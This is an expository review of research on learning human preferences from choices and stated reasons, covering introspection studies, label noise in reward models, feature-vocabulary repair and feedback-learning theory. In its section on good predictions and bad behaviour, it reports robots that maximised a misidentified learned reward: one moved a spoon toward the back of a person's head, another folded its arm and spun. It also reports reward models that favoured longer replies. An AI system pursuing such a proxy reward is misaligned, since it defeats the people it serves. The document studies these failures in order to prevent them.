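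In another study, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons draws attention to poor criteria, while evaluating every attribute makes the options seem more alike. The second effect is a concern for methods that ask people to compare options one feature at a time, such as Peng and colleagues'.

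Experts' taste in jam is a questionable standard for anyone else's. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accepted that objection in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* and used people's own later satisfaction instead. Forty-three women looked at five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous pictures, two of which showed cats. About half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest answered unrelated questions. Each woman then privately chose a poster to take home.

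Of the 21 women who hadn't explained their tastes, 20 (95%) took one of the paintings, compared with 14 of the 22 who had (64%). About 25 days later, the women who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters, on a combined measure that included whether they had hung the poster and how much they liked it. Wilson and colleagues think that people who explain their tastes focus on whatever is easy to put into words and adopt the opinion it implies, and that their usual taste returns over the following weeks.

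A feature query comes after the comparison, so it can't affect that choice, but it could affect the next one. A passenger who has just said "it kept to its lane" may start judging every drive by its lane-keeping. Basu, Singhal and Dragan found that comparisons were more consistent alongside feature queries, but that doesn't rule this out, because such a passenger would also choose very consistently.

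The effect on a learner may be smaller than the poster study suggests. The women had half a page to explain their view of each poster, which demands far more than picking one feature from a list. Wilson and colleagues also mention earlier work in which analysing reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics, but not of those who knew a lot. Analysing reasons may likewise have less effect on the preferences of experienced drivers.

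### Recorded choices can be wrong too

Choice blindness also raises doubts about the choices themselves. If someone can defend the opposite of what they picked a few seconds earlier, their original preference may have been weak. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found a related error in which people confidently rejected outcomes they had wanted after reaching them through an incorrect action. This changed their later preferences.

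In a further experiment, Wu randomly reversed some of the labels in about 160,000 human comparisons, then trained reward models, which score chatbot replies, on them. The usual check is accuracy, the share of new pairs that a model ranks as the annotators did. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5.

The reward signal weakened much faster. Wu measured it as the average gap in score between the preferred reply and the rejected one. The gap halved with about 16% of the labels wrong in a model with 86 million parameters, and with about 33% wrong in one with 2 billion.

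The Bradley-Terry formula predicts much of this difference. Suppose people prefer one reply to another 90% of the time. With β at one, that corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2. If someone reverses 16% of the labels at random, the better reply will win in

0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.1 = 77%

of the recorded comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of 1.2. The gap has nearly halved, but the better reply is still ahead, so accuracy stays the same. A smaller gap is therefore not a serious problem in itself. It resembles a lower β, where the learner is less certain but still has the order right.

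But Wu's models did rank some replies in the wrong order. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model ordered 11% of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. Accuracy barely changed, because nearly half of the new orderings happened to agree with the annotators. With half the labels reversed, using the model to pick the best of up to 64 replies worked no better than picking at random, yet the scores it gave its picks kept rising as it had more replies to choose from.

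Errors did more damage when they fell on close calls. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps changed the order of 40% of the test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the 30% with the largest gaps. Wu argues that choice blindness is also most likely on close calls. The evidence comes from language models acting as judges, which more readily accepted a false account of their choice when their preference was weak, and the same may not be true of people.

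None of this shows how many labels are wrong in practice. The participants in Wu's human experiment made their choice before the page displayed the wrong reply, so a real platform would have recorded what they picked. The 91% measures only how often people fail to object to a false record.

Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56% of pairs, hardly better than chance, but some of the disagreement may reflect different tastes. Records can also be wrong for mundane reasons, such as a scoring bug Wu cites in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. When its developers corrected the ratings, the preferred reply changed in nearly half of all examples.

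### Good predictions, bad behaviour

A system can learn the wrong reward even from perfect choices. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using three simulated robot tasks. For each task, they specified the true reward function and had a computer use it to label 52,326 comparisons, so the labels contained no human error. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, tested it on new ones, then trained a robot to maximise the learned reward.

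| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the robot nearly always approached the person's mouth from the front during training. A reward for moving the spoon further in that direction therefore fitted the comparisons about as well as a reward for bringing it close to the mouth. When the robot maximised the learned reward, it moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, fast arm movements happened to go with slightly higher rewards, so the robot folded its arm and spun.

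Measuring accuracy on new comparisons did not expose the problem, because those comparisons contained the same coincidences. When Tien and colleagues added realistic errors to the labels, accuracy stayed high while the robots' behaviour became much worse. One model with 99.5% accuracy produced worse behaviour than another with 98.5%.

Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the speed of the arm's joints, greatly improved performance in the reaching task. People could identify such inputs, and Tien and colleagues suggest asking them which features matter. Their answers would be one remedy for the weakness of learning from choices, but wouldn't have been enough in the feeding task, where the spoon's position relative to the mouth did matter and the model had learned to use it in the wrong way.

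Later work has found similar problems. Hwang and colleagues' learners, for example, confused size with colour. In Wu's experiment, the smaller reward model scored longer replies somewhat higher even with the original labels, with a correlation of 0.16 between length and score. The correlation rose to 0.29 when 30% of the labels were wrong. Reversing half of the labels removed all information about quality, but the model still tended to rank longer replies higher.

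Supporters of learning from choices can reply that these learners were given the wrong pairs. A small red box next to a large blue one would separate size from colour, and a person who saw the spoon go behind someone's head would reject it. Tien and colleagues agree that collecting comparisons in rounds, or choosing them more carefully, may help, though they explored this only briefly. Such pairs are easier to find if the learner already has a list of features to separate, or if people can watch what the robot does after training and then choose again.

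The itch-scratching task suggests that better data may not always be enough. The robot still failed after Tien and colleagues added more comparisons, used larger models, removed irrelevant inputs and made sure the model had all the information it needed. Performance improved greatly only when they added one feature that recorded whether the robot had managed to scratch. The model could in principle have inferred this from the positions and forces it already received, but it never learned to do so from the comparisons.

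## The case for repairing the vocabulary first

Tien and colleagues' itch-scratching robot did much better once they gave it a feature for scratching. Before that, a person who complained "it never scratched me" would have been right, but the robot had no feature that matched the complaint. Some researchers suspect that many answers about features seem wrong for the same reason. The person knows what they want and says so, but the learner has no way to represent it. On this view, engineers should repair the list of features before anyone judges the answers.

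*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes three faults in such lists. A list may lack a feature that matters, include one that doesn't, or define one at the wrong level, such as "laptop" when the person means all electronics.

### Right answers to the wrong list

Some reasons correspond to no feature the system has. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) describe a woman who pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay farther from her. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but it does have one for distance to the table. Her push also happens to bring the arm closer to the table, so the robot learns to move closer to the table.

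Other words cover several features. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who says "Stay away!" while steering a semi-autonomous car around both a puddle and a traffic cone. "Safe" is even vaguer because it could cover most of the seven driving features.

The meaning of a word can also depend on the situation. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives a kitchen example in which the distance that counts as "too close" to the stove depends on how hot the stove is. When the stove is off, no distance is too close. Likewise, a cup held over a laptop is a problem only if the cup has something in it.

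When people must answer from a fixed menu, any of these mismatches can lead them to name the wrong feature. Suppose the passenger preferred drive A because it took the bends gently, which is not one of the seven features. The passenger still has to choose one of the seven, and picks speed because it sounds closest. The learner then infers that the passenger prefers slow driving, although this passenger is happy to go fast on a straight road.

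A short menu doesn't always lead people to name the wrong feature. In Basu and colleagues' formula, removing one reply leaves the odds between the other replies unchanged. Suppose gentle bends contributed 1.8 to a passenger's preference, distance 0.6 and speed 0.1, but the menu omits bends. A passenger who sets the bends aside and looks for the next largest contributor will name distance more often than speed, which is accurate for the listed features. The wrong answers come from people who instead look for the reply that sounds most like their real reason. In both cases the comparison still misleads the learner, because the learner has to attribute the whole preference to features on its list.

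The learner can also be wrong about which replies the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging and high prices. A passenger who reads only the first three replies on a menu of seven would mislead a learner in the same way. In the paper's simulations with demonstrations, such errors often did not change the robot's behaviour, but in the worst cases the robot inferred the opposite of the true reward.

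### Noticing that a feature is missing

Someone has to notice that a feature is missing before it can be added. Most learners fix the rationality coefficient, β, in advance, but Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues estimate it together with the weights and treat a low value as a warning sign. A high β fits the data if some set of weights makes the person's behaviour look sensible. If no set does, only a β near zero fits, which would mean the person was acting almost at random. People seldom do that, so a low β suggests that they care about something missing from the feature list.

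Suppose the learner finds the weights that best fit the passenger's twenty choices, and under those weights the two drives in every pair differ in reward by 1. If the passenger picked the higher-scoring drive 19 times, the best-fitting β is ln(19/1), or about 2.9. If they picked it only 11 times, β is ln(11/9), or about 0.2. Doubling every weight and halving β would give the same predictions, so β is meaningful only if the overall size of the weights is fixed.

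For physical corrections, the 2018 paper by Bobu and colleagues uses a shortcut that is fast enough to run while the robot moves:

β = k / (2 × (|u|² − |u*|²))

Here u is the person's push, expressed as forces on the robot's k joints, and u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If the woman had wanted the arm nearer the table, she could have pushed straight down. Her sideways push took much more effort than the change in the arm's height above the table required, so the difference in the formula is large and β is small. With seven joints and a squared force of 10 for the person's push, β is 3.5 if the gentlest push has a squared force of 9, but only 0.4 if it has a squared force of 2.

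The robot then learns less from a push the less likely it is that the push concerned a feature on its list. Twelve people tested this by correcting a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In the half of the tasks where the feature they were correcting was missing from the list, the robot that estimated β got significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that learned fully from every push, and participants noticed fewer unwanted changes. When the feature was on the list, the two robots did about equally well. If the feature is missing, the method keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing, but the robot still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

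In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues extended the idea to full demonstrations. Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficient movement, distance to the table and distance to the laptop.

| What people tried to do | On the robot's list? | What the robot inferred |
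|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights with a high β, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | No clear weights and a low β |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | From some demonstrations, a high β and the wrong feature: distance to the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Little from a single demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 |

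The result in the third row is a serious problem for the whole approach. From the new starting position, some of the movements that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, so the laptop feature explained them well and β gave no warning. The same could happen in the car. If drives with gentle bends are usually slow, speed will explain both the passenger's choices and their menu answers. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that richer sets of features make this worse, because some combination will fit almost anything, and that only more varied input can reveal that a feature is missing.

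In the last row, having a feature with the right name was not enough, because the robot's feature did not measure what the person meant. It added up the cup's distance to the table at every moment, so the best possible path lowered the cup to the table at once and kept it there. Most people lowered it gradually, which looked like a poor attempt by that measure.

A low β doesn't prove that a feature is missing, either. Bobu and colleagues note that their method can't tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave. A passenger who chooses in an unusual but consistent way could also produce a low β.

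### Showing the robot what a word means

Once β falls below a threshold, the robot can ask for help. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), the person teaches the missing feature by guiding the robot from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, a movement called a feature trace. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in several directions and from different heights.

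A neural network learns to give every state a value between 0 and 1 for the new feature, φ. Training uses each pair of states in a trace as a comparison, with the earlier state as the likely winner, and applies the Bradley-Terry formula to φ instead of the whole reward. The formula allows for mistakes, such as those caused by an unsteady hand. Training also counts the starting points of different traces as ties, and their end points too, so that "strong" and "weak" mean the same thing in every trace. This yields a lot of training data for little effort. A trace of 39 states, the average in one experiment, contains 741 pairs, and ten such traces with their ties give 7,500 comparisons.

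The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero, goes back to the correction it couldn't explain, and updates the weights.

Bobu and colleagues compared this method with one that learns the reward directly from demonstrations of the whole task, using three tasks in which two features were known and one was missing. At every number of traces from one to ten, this method learned a reward closer to the true one than the other method did with the same number of demonstrations, even though the demonstrations were longer. The robot's behaviour under that reward also scored better on 100 new pairs of start and end points.

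An expert provided the traces in those tests. The team then asked 12 people to teach three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. Their features were far better than untrained ones. They had somewhat larger errors than the expert's, but the difference was not statistically significant. Rewards built on these features still beat the rival method, even though that method used an expert's demonstrations on the real robot.

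But everyone in that study had a technical background, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Some reasons are also hard to demonstrate. Bobu and colleagues note that people might not know how to teach a feature as abstract as comfort, which is a reason a passenger might give. The researchers also had to train the network on either positions or orientations, because it learned accidental patterns when given both. So somebody had to know roughly what kind of feature was missing.

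*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) trains a neural network to learn the reward from scratch instead of using a list of features. The network therefore has no named features to match people's words against.

### Adding a word to a shared vocabulary

Soni and colleagues start from the word itself. In their crafting game, the agent has to deliver a ladder, and its quickest source of reward lies in the storage area that the user wants it to avoid. The agent sees only images, and the system adds the missing concept as follows:

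1. The user links the missing concept to a known one. For example, the agent has to be in the storage area to pick up the broken ladder.
2. The agent moves at random until it picks up the broken ladder. The moment just before must then be an example of the new concept.
3. From such moments, the agent takes a few random steps to find similar scenes. It also collects scenes from all over the game, most of which will be counterexamples.
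4. The user labels the scenes by saying whether the agent is in the storage area.
5. The system trains a classifier on the labels and penalises the agent whenever the classifier detects the storage area.

In tests on ten maps, the trained agents always delivered the ladder and stayed out of the storage area, while an agent trained without the preference always entered it. This took 303 labels when the known concept followed directly from the missing one. When the two were further apart, it took about 380 labels, plus 15 or 30 boxes drawn around the relevant part of an image.

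Providing 303 labels is a lot of work for one word. It would take about 15 minutes at 3 seconds per label, the time Raghavan and colleagues' participants needed to judge a word. The user in these tests was also a program that never made a mistake. A real user would have to understand the game well enough to supply the causal link. Soni and colleagues point out that the system keeps the concept, so later users can use it without any teaching. This works well for a storage area, which has visible boundaries, but less well for words that people use differently.

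### When the meaning depends on the situation

A passenger might want plenty of space on motorways and low speeds near schools. They could answer every feature query correctly by naming distance on motorways and speed near schools. But a learner with one fixed weight per feature would give both features moderate weight everywhere. The answers would also appear inconsistent under this model, so the learner might lower β even though the passenger had been consistent.

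Forsey-Smerek and colleagues separate how much a person values a feature from how much it matters in a given situation. They show the person two scenes and ask in which one the robot better respects a particular feature, such as distance from the laptop. A scene with an empty cup near the laptop would rank above one with a full cup in the same place. If the stove is off in both scenes, the person can say that the robot respects distance from the stove equally well.

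The system uses these answers to train a small neural network for each feature. The network takes the feature's ordinary value and a description of the scene and produces an adjusted value, which the researchers call a calibrated feature. After this training, the system asks which scenes the person prefers overall and uses those choices to fit one weight per calibrated feature. Nobody has to specify that the stove's temperature is the relevant part of the scene.

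The researchers tested this with simulated users in three robot tasks. When context affected one feature, the system received answers to 100 questions about that feature, while rival methods received 100 general comparisons. With calibrated features, learning a new set of preferences then took a tenth as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy, and results were up to 15% better with only five to ten comparisons. The advantage shrank when context affected all three features. In the single-feature test, the researchers assumed that users could tell which feature depended on context.

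Twelve people then taught a simulated robot how far a utensil should stay from a person and from a stove by answering 100 questions for each feature. They rated the calibrated features as significantly closer to their preferences than the original ones, even after 25 questions. Ratings rose again with 50 questions but levelled off between 50 and 100.

The study also gives the best evidence here that people mean different things by the same word. Six of the 12 people broadly agreed on how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, while the other six described five different patterns. For the stove, seven shared a pattern and five each had their own. One shared definition of each feature would therefore have been wrong for about half of these people, even if they had all named the right feature.

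### Using language models as interpreters

Language models can now do some of this matching without a teaching session. Peng and colleagues use one to parse people's descriptions. Abi Nader and colleagues use two for a driver who steers and speaks at the same time. One model marks the features that the words refer to. The other suggests how to change each feature's weight and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. The learner combines this suggestion with what the steering implies, relying more on the steering when the confidence is lower.

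When the driver says "Stay away!" near a puddle and a cone, the system can mark both features, suggest a small change and use the steering to work out which one the driver meant. "Stay away from the cones" produces a large, confident change to one weight. In simulated driving and robot manipulation, this method reduced the error in the learned reward by more than 70% compared with learning from physical corrections alone or combining the two signals by simpler rules. People who tried it also preferred the resulting behaviour. The method works for words that could refer to several features, but the list of features stays fixed, so it can't help with a reason that isn't on it.

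*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* presents a system that edits the list of features. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model checks whether the existing features can account for the remark. If they can't, it proposes a new feature and writes the code to measure it. It then may broaden some features, for example from laptops to all electronics, and removes those that seem irrelevant. The robot still learns the weights from demonstrations.

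Tests in a small grid world show why adding features is not enough. On a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 the worst, an earlier method that could only add features scored 1.00 when a feature was missing but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. The system with all three kinds of edit consistently earned higher rewards than the methods it was compared with. The experiments included people's naturally worded corrections and demonstrations on a real robot.

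Writing one sentence takes much less effort than giving 300 labels, but the language model fills in the rest of the meaning from general knowledge. It may well infer correctly that someone who protects a laptop would also protect a phone. It is less likely to infer correctly what one passenger means by "calm", given how much Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' participants differed over a sharp utensil.

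### What a better vocabulary can't fix

These methods work best when people know that the learner has misunderstood them. Bobu and colleagues argue that someone who has just corrected a robot presumably knows what they were trying to correct. That is reasonable for a person who has pushed a robot's arm away from a laptop. But a passenger comparing two finished drives hasn't tried to change anything, and whether they know why they preferred one is the point in dispute. If they mistakenly believe that lane-keeping decided it, they will find lane-keeping among the available features and have no reason to ask for a new one.

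The effort also adds up if several features need repair:

| Repair | What the person provides | Who provided it in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching a feature by movement | About 10 traces per feature | An expert and 12 people with technical backgrounds |
| Adding a concept | 303 to 382 labels and a causal link | A simulated user |
| Adjusting a feature to context | 25 to 100 comparisons per feature | Simulated users and 12 people |

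Even so, some repair has to come before any check on the answer, because the learner can't compare "it kept to its lane" with the passenger's choices until it has identified which of its features the phrase refers to. Asking the passenger to point out moments when the car did this well or badly might be enough, and would take far less effort than teaching a new feature.

But vocabulary can't explain every wrong answer. In Nisbett and Bellows' study of the job applicant, the facts were in plain English, and readers were still wrong about which of them had affected how much they liked her. The passenger in the original example was offered both lane-keeping and distance and chose the wrong one. None of the studies of vocabulary repair measured how often people choose the wrong feature when the right one is available, because the researchers or a simulation usually specified what the person wanted,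 or the participants judged the results for themselves.

A system that understands words well can make such a mistake worse. In Abi Nader and colleagues' method, the weights of features the driver didn't mention hardly change, however the driver steers. A small constant controls this. If it is 0.01, the weight of an unmentioned feature responds to the steering about a hundredth as much as that of a mentioned one. Suppose a driver swerves to avoid a puddle but says "stay away from the cones". If the language model takes the words literally, the learner will largely discard the evidence about the puddle, even though the swerve was right.

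## Checking feature answers against comparisons

The driver who swerved around the puddle and the passenger who chose drive A for its distance from traffic both did the right thing but explained it badly. The passenger, for example, credited the drive's lane-keeping. In both cases the person's behaviour is evidence against their explanation, and according to the fourth view, a learner should use such evidence to test feature answers.

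### Allowing for the obvious answer

The cheapest check needs no extra questions, only a different model of how people answer. The formula that Basu and colleagues use has no place for a passenger who names a feature merely because it is conspicuous. One extra term can allow for this. Suppose that with probability ε the passenger names whatever stands out, and otherwise answers as the original formula predicts:

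P(passenger names f) = (1 − ε) × (probability from the original formula) + ε × S(f)

Here S(f) is 1 for the feature that stands out and 0 for all the others.

In the earlier example with invented weights, the passenger always chose the drive with more distance but always credited lane-keeping, and after ten rounds the learner favoured the wrong weights by 55 to 1. Now let lane-keeping be the feature that stands out, and set ε to 0.5. The chance of hearing "lane-keeping" becomes:

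Under the true weights: 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 = 0.56

Under the rival weights: 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 = 0.94

Each wrong answer now favours the rival by only 1.7 to 1 (0.94 / 0.56), instead of 7.4 to 1. Each correct choice still favours the truth by about 5 to 1, so a full round favours the truth by about 3 to 1. After ten rounds, the odds are about 49,000 to 1 in favour of the true weights.

An answer of "distance" still favours the true weights by 7.4 to 1, because its probability halves under both sets of weights. The learner discounts only the answer that was likely regardless of the weights, whereas lowering β weakens every answer.

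The value of ε doesn't have to be accurate. In this example, any value above about 7% makes the odds favor the truth. If the passenger really does care most about lane-keeping, discounting the answers mainly slows the learner down. Using the answers alone, it would need nine mentions of lane-keeping instead of three to reach odds of 100 to 1.

Someone has to know which feature stands out. Nisbett and Bellows' study of the job applicant suggests one way to find out: asking people who haven't seen the drives what they would expect to matter. If these outsiders mostly say "lane-keeping", the learner has reason to discount that answer when a passenger gives it.

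The extra term is also not enough if the preferred drive is always better on both features. The choices then provide no evidence for either set of weights over the other, and ten wrong answers still favour the wrong set by about 180 to 1, compared with 485 million to 1 in the original model. The learner needs choices that can show that an answer is wrong.

### Predicting choices the learner hasn't seen

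A learner can look for such contradictions in comparisons it already has:

1. Set some of the passenger's comparisons aside.
2. Fit weights to the rest twice, once with only the features the passenger named and once with all seven.
3. Use each set of weights to predict the choices it set aside.

| Named features alone | All features | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Predict well | Predict about as well | The named features are enough for these pairs |
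| Near 50% | Predict well | The passenger left out something important, and may have named the wrong feature |
| Near 50% | Near 50% | A feature is missing from the list, the choices are erratic, or there are too few of them |

Researchers have run a similar test on text, where people mark the words that justify a label and a model then predicts the label from those words alone. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reports that models predicted well from the marked words in datasets of fact-checking, reading comprehension and film reviews, but poorly for the sentiment of single sentences and for personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. People's success at marking useful words in one task is therefore weak evidence that they will succeed in another.

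The score also depends on how the model was trained. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) explains that a model trained on whole texts tends to understate the value of the marked words, while a model adapted to the marked words tends to overstate it. The true value is probably somewhere in between.

Refitting the weights can also make a passenger's answer look more accurate than it is. Suppose the passenger names lane-keeping but cares only about distance. If the drive with more distance also keeps its lane better in eight of the ten test pairs, a learner that uses only lane-keeping will predict 80% of the choices correctly. Tien and colleagues' robots had the same problem on a larger scale, because their test comparisons contained the same coincidences as their training data. The test pairs therefore need to include some in which the named feature and the alternatives favour different drives.

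Each person in Basu and colleagues' study answered twenty comparisons per method, which is few for checking feature answers. If the learner sets ten aside for testing, a predictor that is right 80% of the time will often score 70% or 90% by luck. The learner must then fit seven weights to the other ten choices, so predictions from the full list of features may be worse than predictions from the named features alone, even when the passenger has left out something important. The learner can make better use of the data by fitting the weights to nineteen choices, predicting the twentieth and repeating this for every choice, but this doesn't remove the problem.

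Chatbot developers use a looser version of this check on *rubrics*, which are written lists of criteria for judging replies. Language models write the rubrics, and the developers keep those that lead to the same verdict as the human label. *OpenRubrics* (2025) filters its rubrics this way. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) generates five candidate rubrics for each labelled pair and refines or discards those whose verdict doesn't match the label. It calls this step a "weak safeguard" against self-reinforcing errors.

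It is fair to call the check "weak" because it uses the same pair that the rubric was written to explain. The passenger's wrong answer would pass it. Drive A did keep its lane better than drive B, so "prefer the better lane-keeper" gives the right result for that pair. But it gives the wrong result for drives C and D, where the better lane-keeper follows other cars closely.

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, found that judging with bad criteria can be worse than judging with none. For 300 difficult comparisons, they had GPT-5 sort model-written rubrics into good and bad. A judge built on Qwen3-8B was right 61% of the time without a rubric, 75% with a good one and 49% with a bad one. Their system generates sixteen rubrics for each training pair and measures how far each one moves a model towards or away from the known preference. One model then learns to write rubrics, and another learns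 which to ignore, using the most helpful and most misleading examples. This raised the judge's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 74.7% to 78.5%. Models wrote all of these criteria, so the result supports the sorting method but doesn't show how often people's own reasons mislead.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

A more direct test is to show the passenger pairs of drives that differ only in lane-keeping. If lane-keeping decided the original choice, the passenger should usually pick the drive with better lane-keeping. If their picks look random, they probably named the wrong feature. The same test can reveal a feature they left out. If a passenger never mentioned distance but consistently picks the drive that leaves more room, they care about distance.

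Choices are noisy, so the learner needs several pairs and a pass mark. The table assumes ten pairs. The last column describes someone who picks the expected drive 83% of the time. People would choose at that rate if the drives differed by one unit of reward and β were 1.6, the pilot estimate for comparisons without feature queries.

| Pass mark | Someone choosing at random passes | Someone 83% consistent passes |
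|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 17% | 93% |
| 8 of 10 | 5.5% | 77% |
| 9 of 10 | 1% | 47% |

A pass mark of eight out of ten is a reasonable compromise, but it still fails nearly a quarter of people who care about the feature. With twenty pairs and a pass mark of fourteen, random choosers pass about 6% of the time and consistent choosers 96%. These figures also assume that the direction of the preference is known in advance. If a passenger might either like or dislike speed, the test has to accept both directions, and someone choosing at random will pick the same direction at least eight times out of ten in 11% of tests.

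The size of the difference matters as much as the number of pairs. The passenger in the original example gives lane-keeping a weight of 0.1, so a drive that scores 10 for lane-keeping beats one that scores 0 by one unit of reward. The passenger would prefer it fairly consistently, and the learner might conclude that the original answer was right. The learner should use the same differences as in the pair A and B to find out what decided that choice. With a difference of 2 in lane-keeping, this passenger picks the drive with better lane-keeping 55% of the time and passes the eight-of-ten test only 10% of the time. With a difference of 3 in distance, they pick the drive that keeps more distance 86% of the time and pass the test 84% of the time.

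*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) applies controlled changes of this kind to AI models that judge recorded speech. The researchers altered a single acoustic cue and compared the judges' verdicts with their stated reasons. The reasons were often generic and did not name the altered cue. The order of the recordings also strongly affected several judges, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders. A test with human passengers needs the same precaution, because the position of the stockings influenced Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers.

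The choices should also be independent of the answer they are used to check, since giving a reason may influence later choices. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of computer-generated speech in Indian languages, raters chose between two recordings. The software locked that choice before showing the six qualities they had to assess, so that they couldn't change it to fit their reasons. This doesn't protect later choices, so the safest comparisons for testing an answer are those the passenger made before giving it.

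If a test fails, the passenger may not care about the feature or may not have noticed the difference. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe the same ambiguity in demonstrations. If a person paid no attention to a feature while teaching, every weight for that feature explains their behaviour equally well, so no analysis of the data can separate indifference from inattention. Their robot therefore tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations.

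In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues used comparisons instead. Twelve people answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks, under four versions of the method. Naming the uncertain feature reduced their workload and helped the robot. But the researchers had told participants what the robot should aim for, so the study measured how well people applied a known goal rather than how well they knew their own. Naming a feature can also make it stand out, which may be what misled the passenger.

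Keeping attention on one feature can also hinder learning. In the simulations with a single uncertain feature, learning with these messages improved quickly and then got worse, because the simulated people ignored everything except the named feature and the robot learned nothing more about how to balance it against the others. One of the twelve participants similarly wasn't sure how much priority to give the feature.

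A pair like C and D avoids this problem because it makes the passenger choose between lane-keeping and distance. It also gives a quick result when the learner already suspects a particular alternative set of weights. The passenger picks D 80% of the time under their own weights, but would do so only 10% of the time if they cared mainly about lane-keeping. Each pick of D therefore favours the passenger's own weights by about 8 to 1. Two picks favour them by about 64 to 1, which outweighs one "lane-keeping" answer about drives A and B, since that answer favours the other weights by about 46 to 1.

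### Guarantees for learners with fallible teachers

Some theorists have worked out how much damage wrong explanations can do in the worst case. They study a learner that sorts items into categories and justifies each label by citing an earlier item. For example, it might call a horse a zebra and point to a zebra it saw before. The teacher then gives the correct label and a feature that separates the two animals, such as the lack of stripes.

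The theory assumes that items fall into m groups. All items in a group have the same label, and a single feature separates any two groups with different labels. If the teacher is always right, a learner can limit its total mistakes to about m², however many features exist.

Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, let the teacher be wrong about up to k items, which they call exceptions. Their learner keeps a list of rules and counts how often the teacher names each feature against each rule. It adds a feature to a rule only after more than s mentions, where s is the largest number of exceptions that could wrongly cite the same feature against the same rule. At least one of those mentions must then be sound. The learner also deletes rules that grow too long or attract too many stray mentions. It makes at most

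(m + k) × ((s + 1)(m − 1) + k + 2)

mistakes.

Dasgupta and Sabato proved that treating each exception as its own group, and the teacher as otherwise perfect, can fail badly. In one case, a single exception turns one group into at least d + 1 groups, where d is the number of available features. That means at least eight groups with seven driving features. With a thousand words as features, it means at least 1,001, and the limit of m² mistakes rises to about a million.

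*Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) gives a simpler method with a better guarantee. The learner adds each named feature to a rule immediately, but deletes the rule when it contains m features. A sound rule never reaches m features, because it needs at most one to exclude each of the other m − 1 groups. A rule with m features must therefore contain a bad explanation or have started from an exception. Each exception can spoil only one rule, and each rule can cause at most m mistakes before the learner deletes it.

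| Method | Most mistakes possible | With 5 groups and 10 exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and Sabato | (m + k) × ((s + 1)(m − 1) + k + 2) | 360 if at most 2 exceptions agree, 840 if all 10 can |
| Sabato | m(m − 1) + mk | 70 |

Sabato also studied items that arrive at random, with a fixed share of exceptions. Under the earlier guarantee, the mistake rate could settle at up to about m² times that share. With five groups and 5% exceptions, that limit is about 125%, so the guarantee is worthless. Under Sabato's method, the mistake rate approaches the exception rate, so this learner would eventually be wrong about 5% of the time.

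These results assume that the groups have a particular structure. Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025) removed that assumption in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*. Suppose a learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect teacher, where d no longer stands for the number of features. Restarting the learner whenever it exceeds d mistakes limits the total to (k + 1)d + k when there are k exceptions. The paper proves that no method can do much better in general. For some kinds of teacher, no learner can guarantee that its mistakes beyond the exceptions become rare over time.

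When a learner gets only labels, k wrong labels cause about k mistakes, plus a term that grows more slowly. With explanations, each exception can cause about d mistakes. In Bar Oz and colleagues' worst case, the learner gains nothing from explanations until it has collected d of them for the same earlier item, and if that item was itself an exception, all d are useless. But in another of their examples, a learner that gets explanations from a perfect teacher makes one mistake and then knows the whole rule, while a learner without explanations can go on making mistakes forever.

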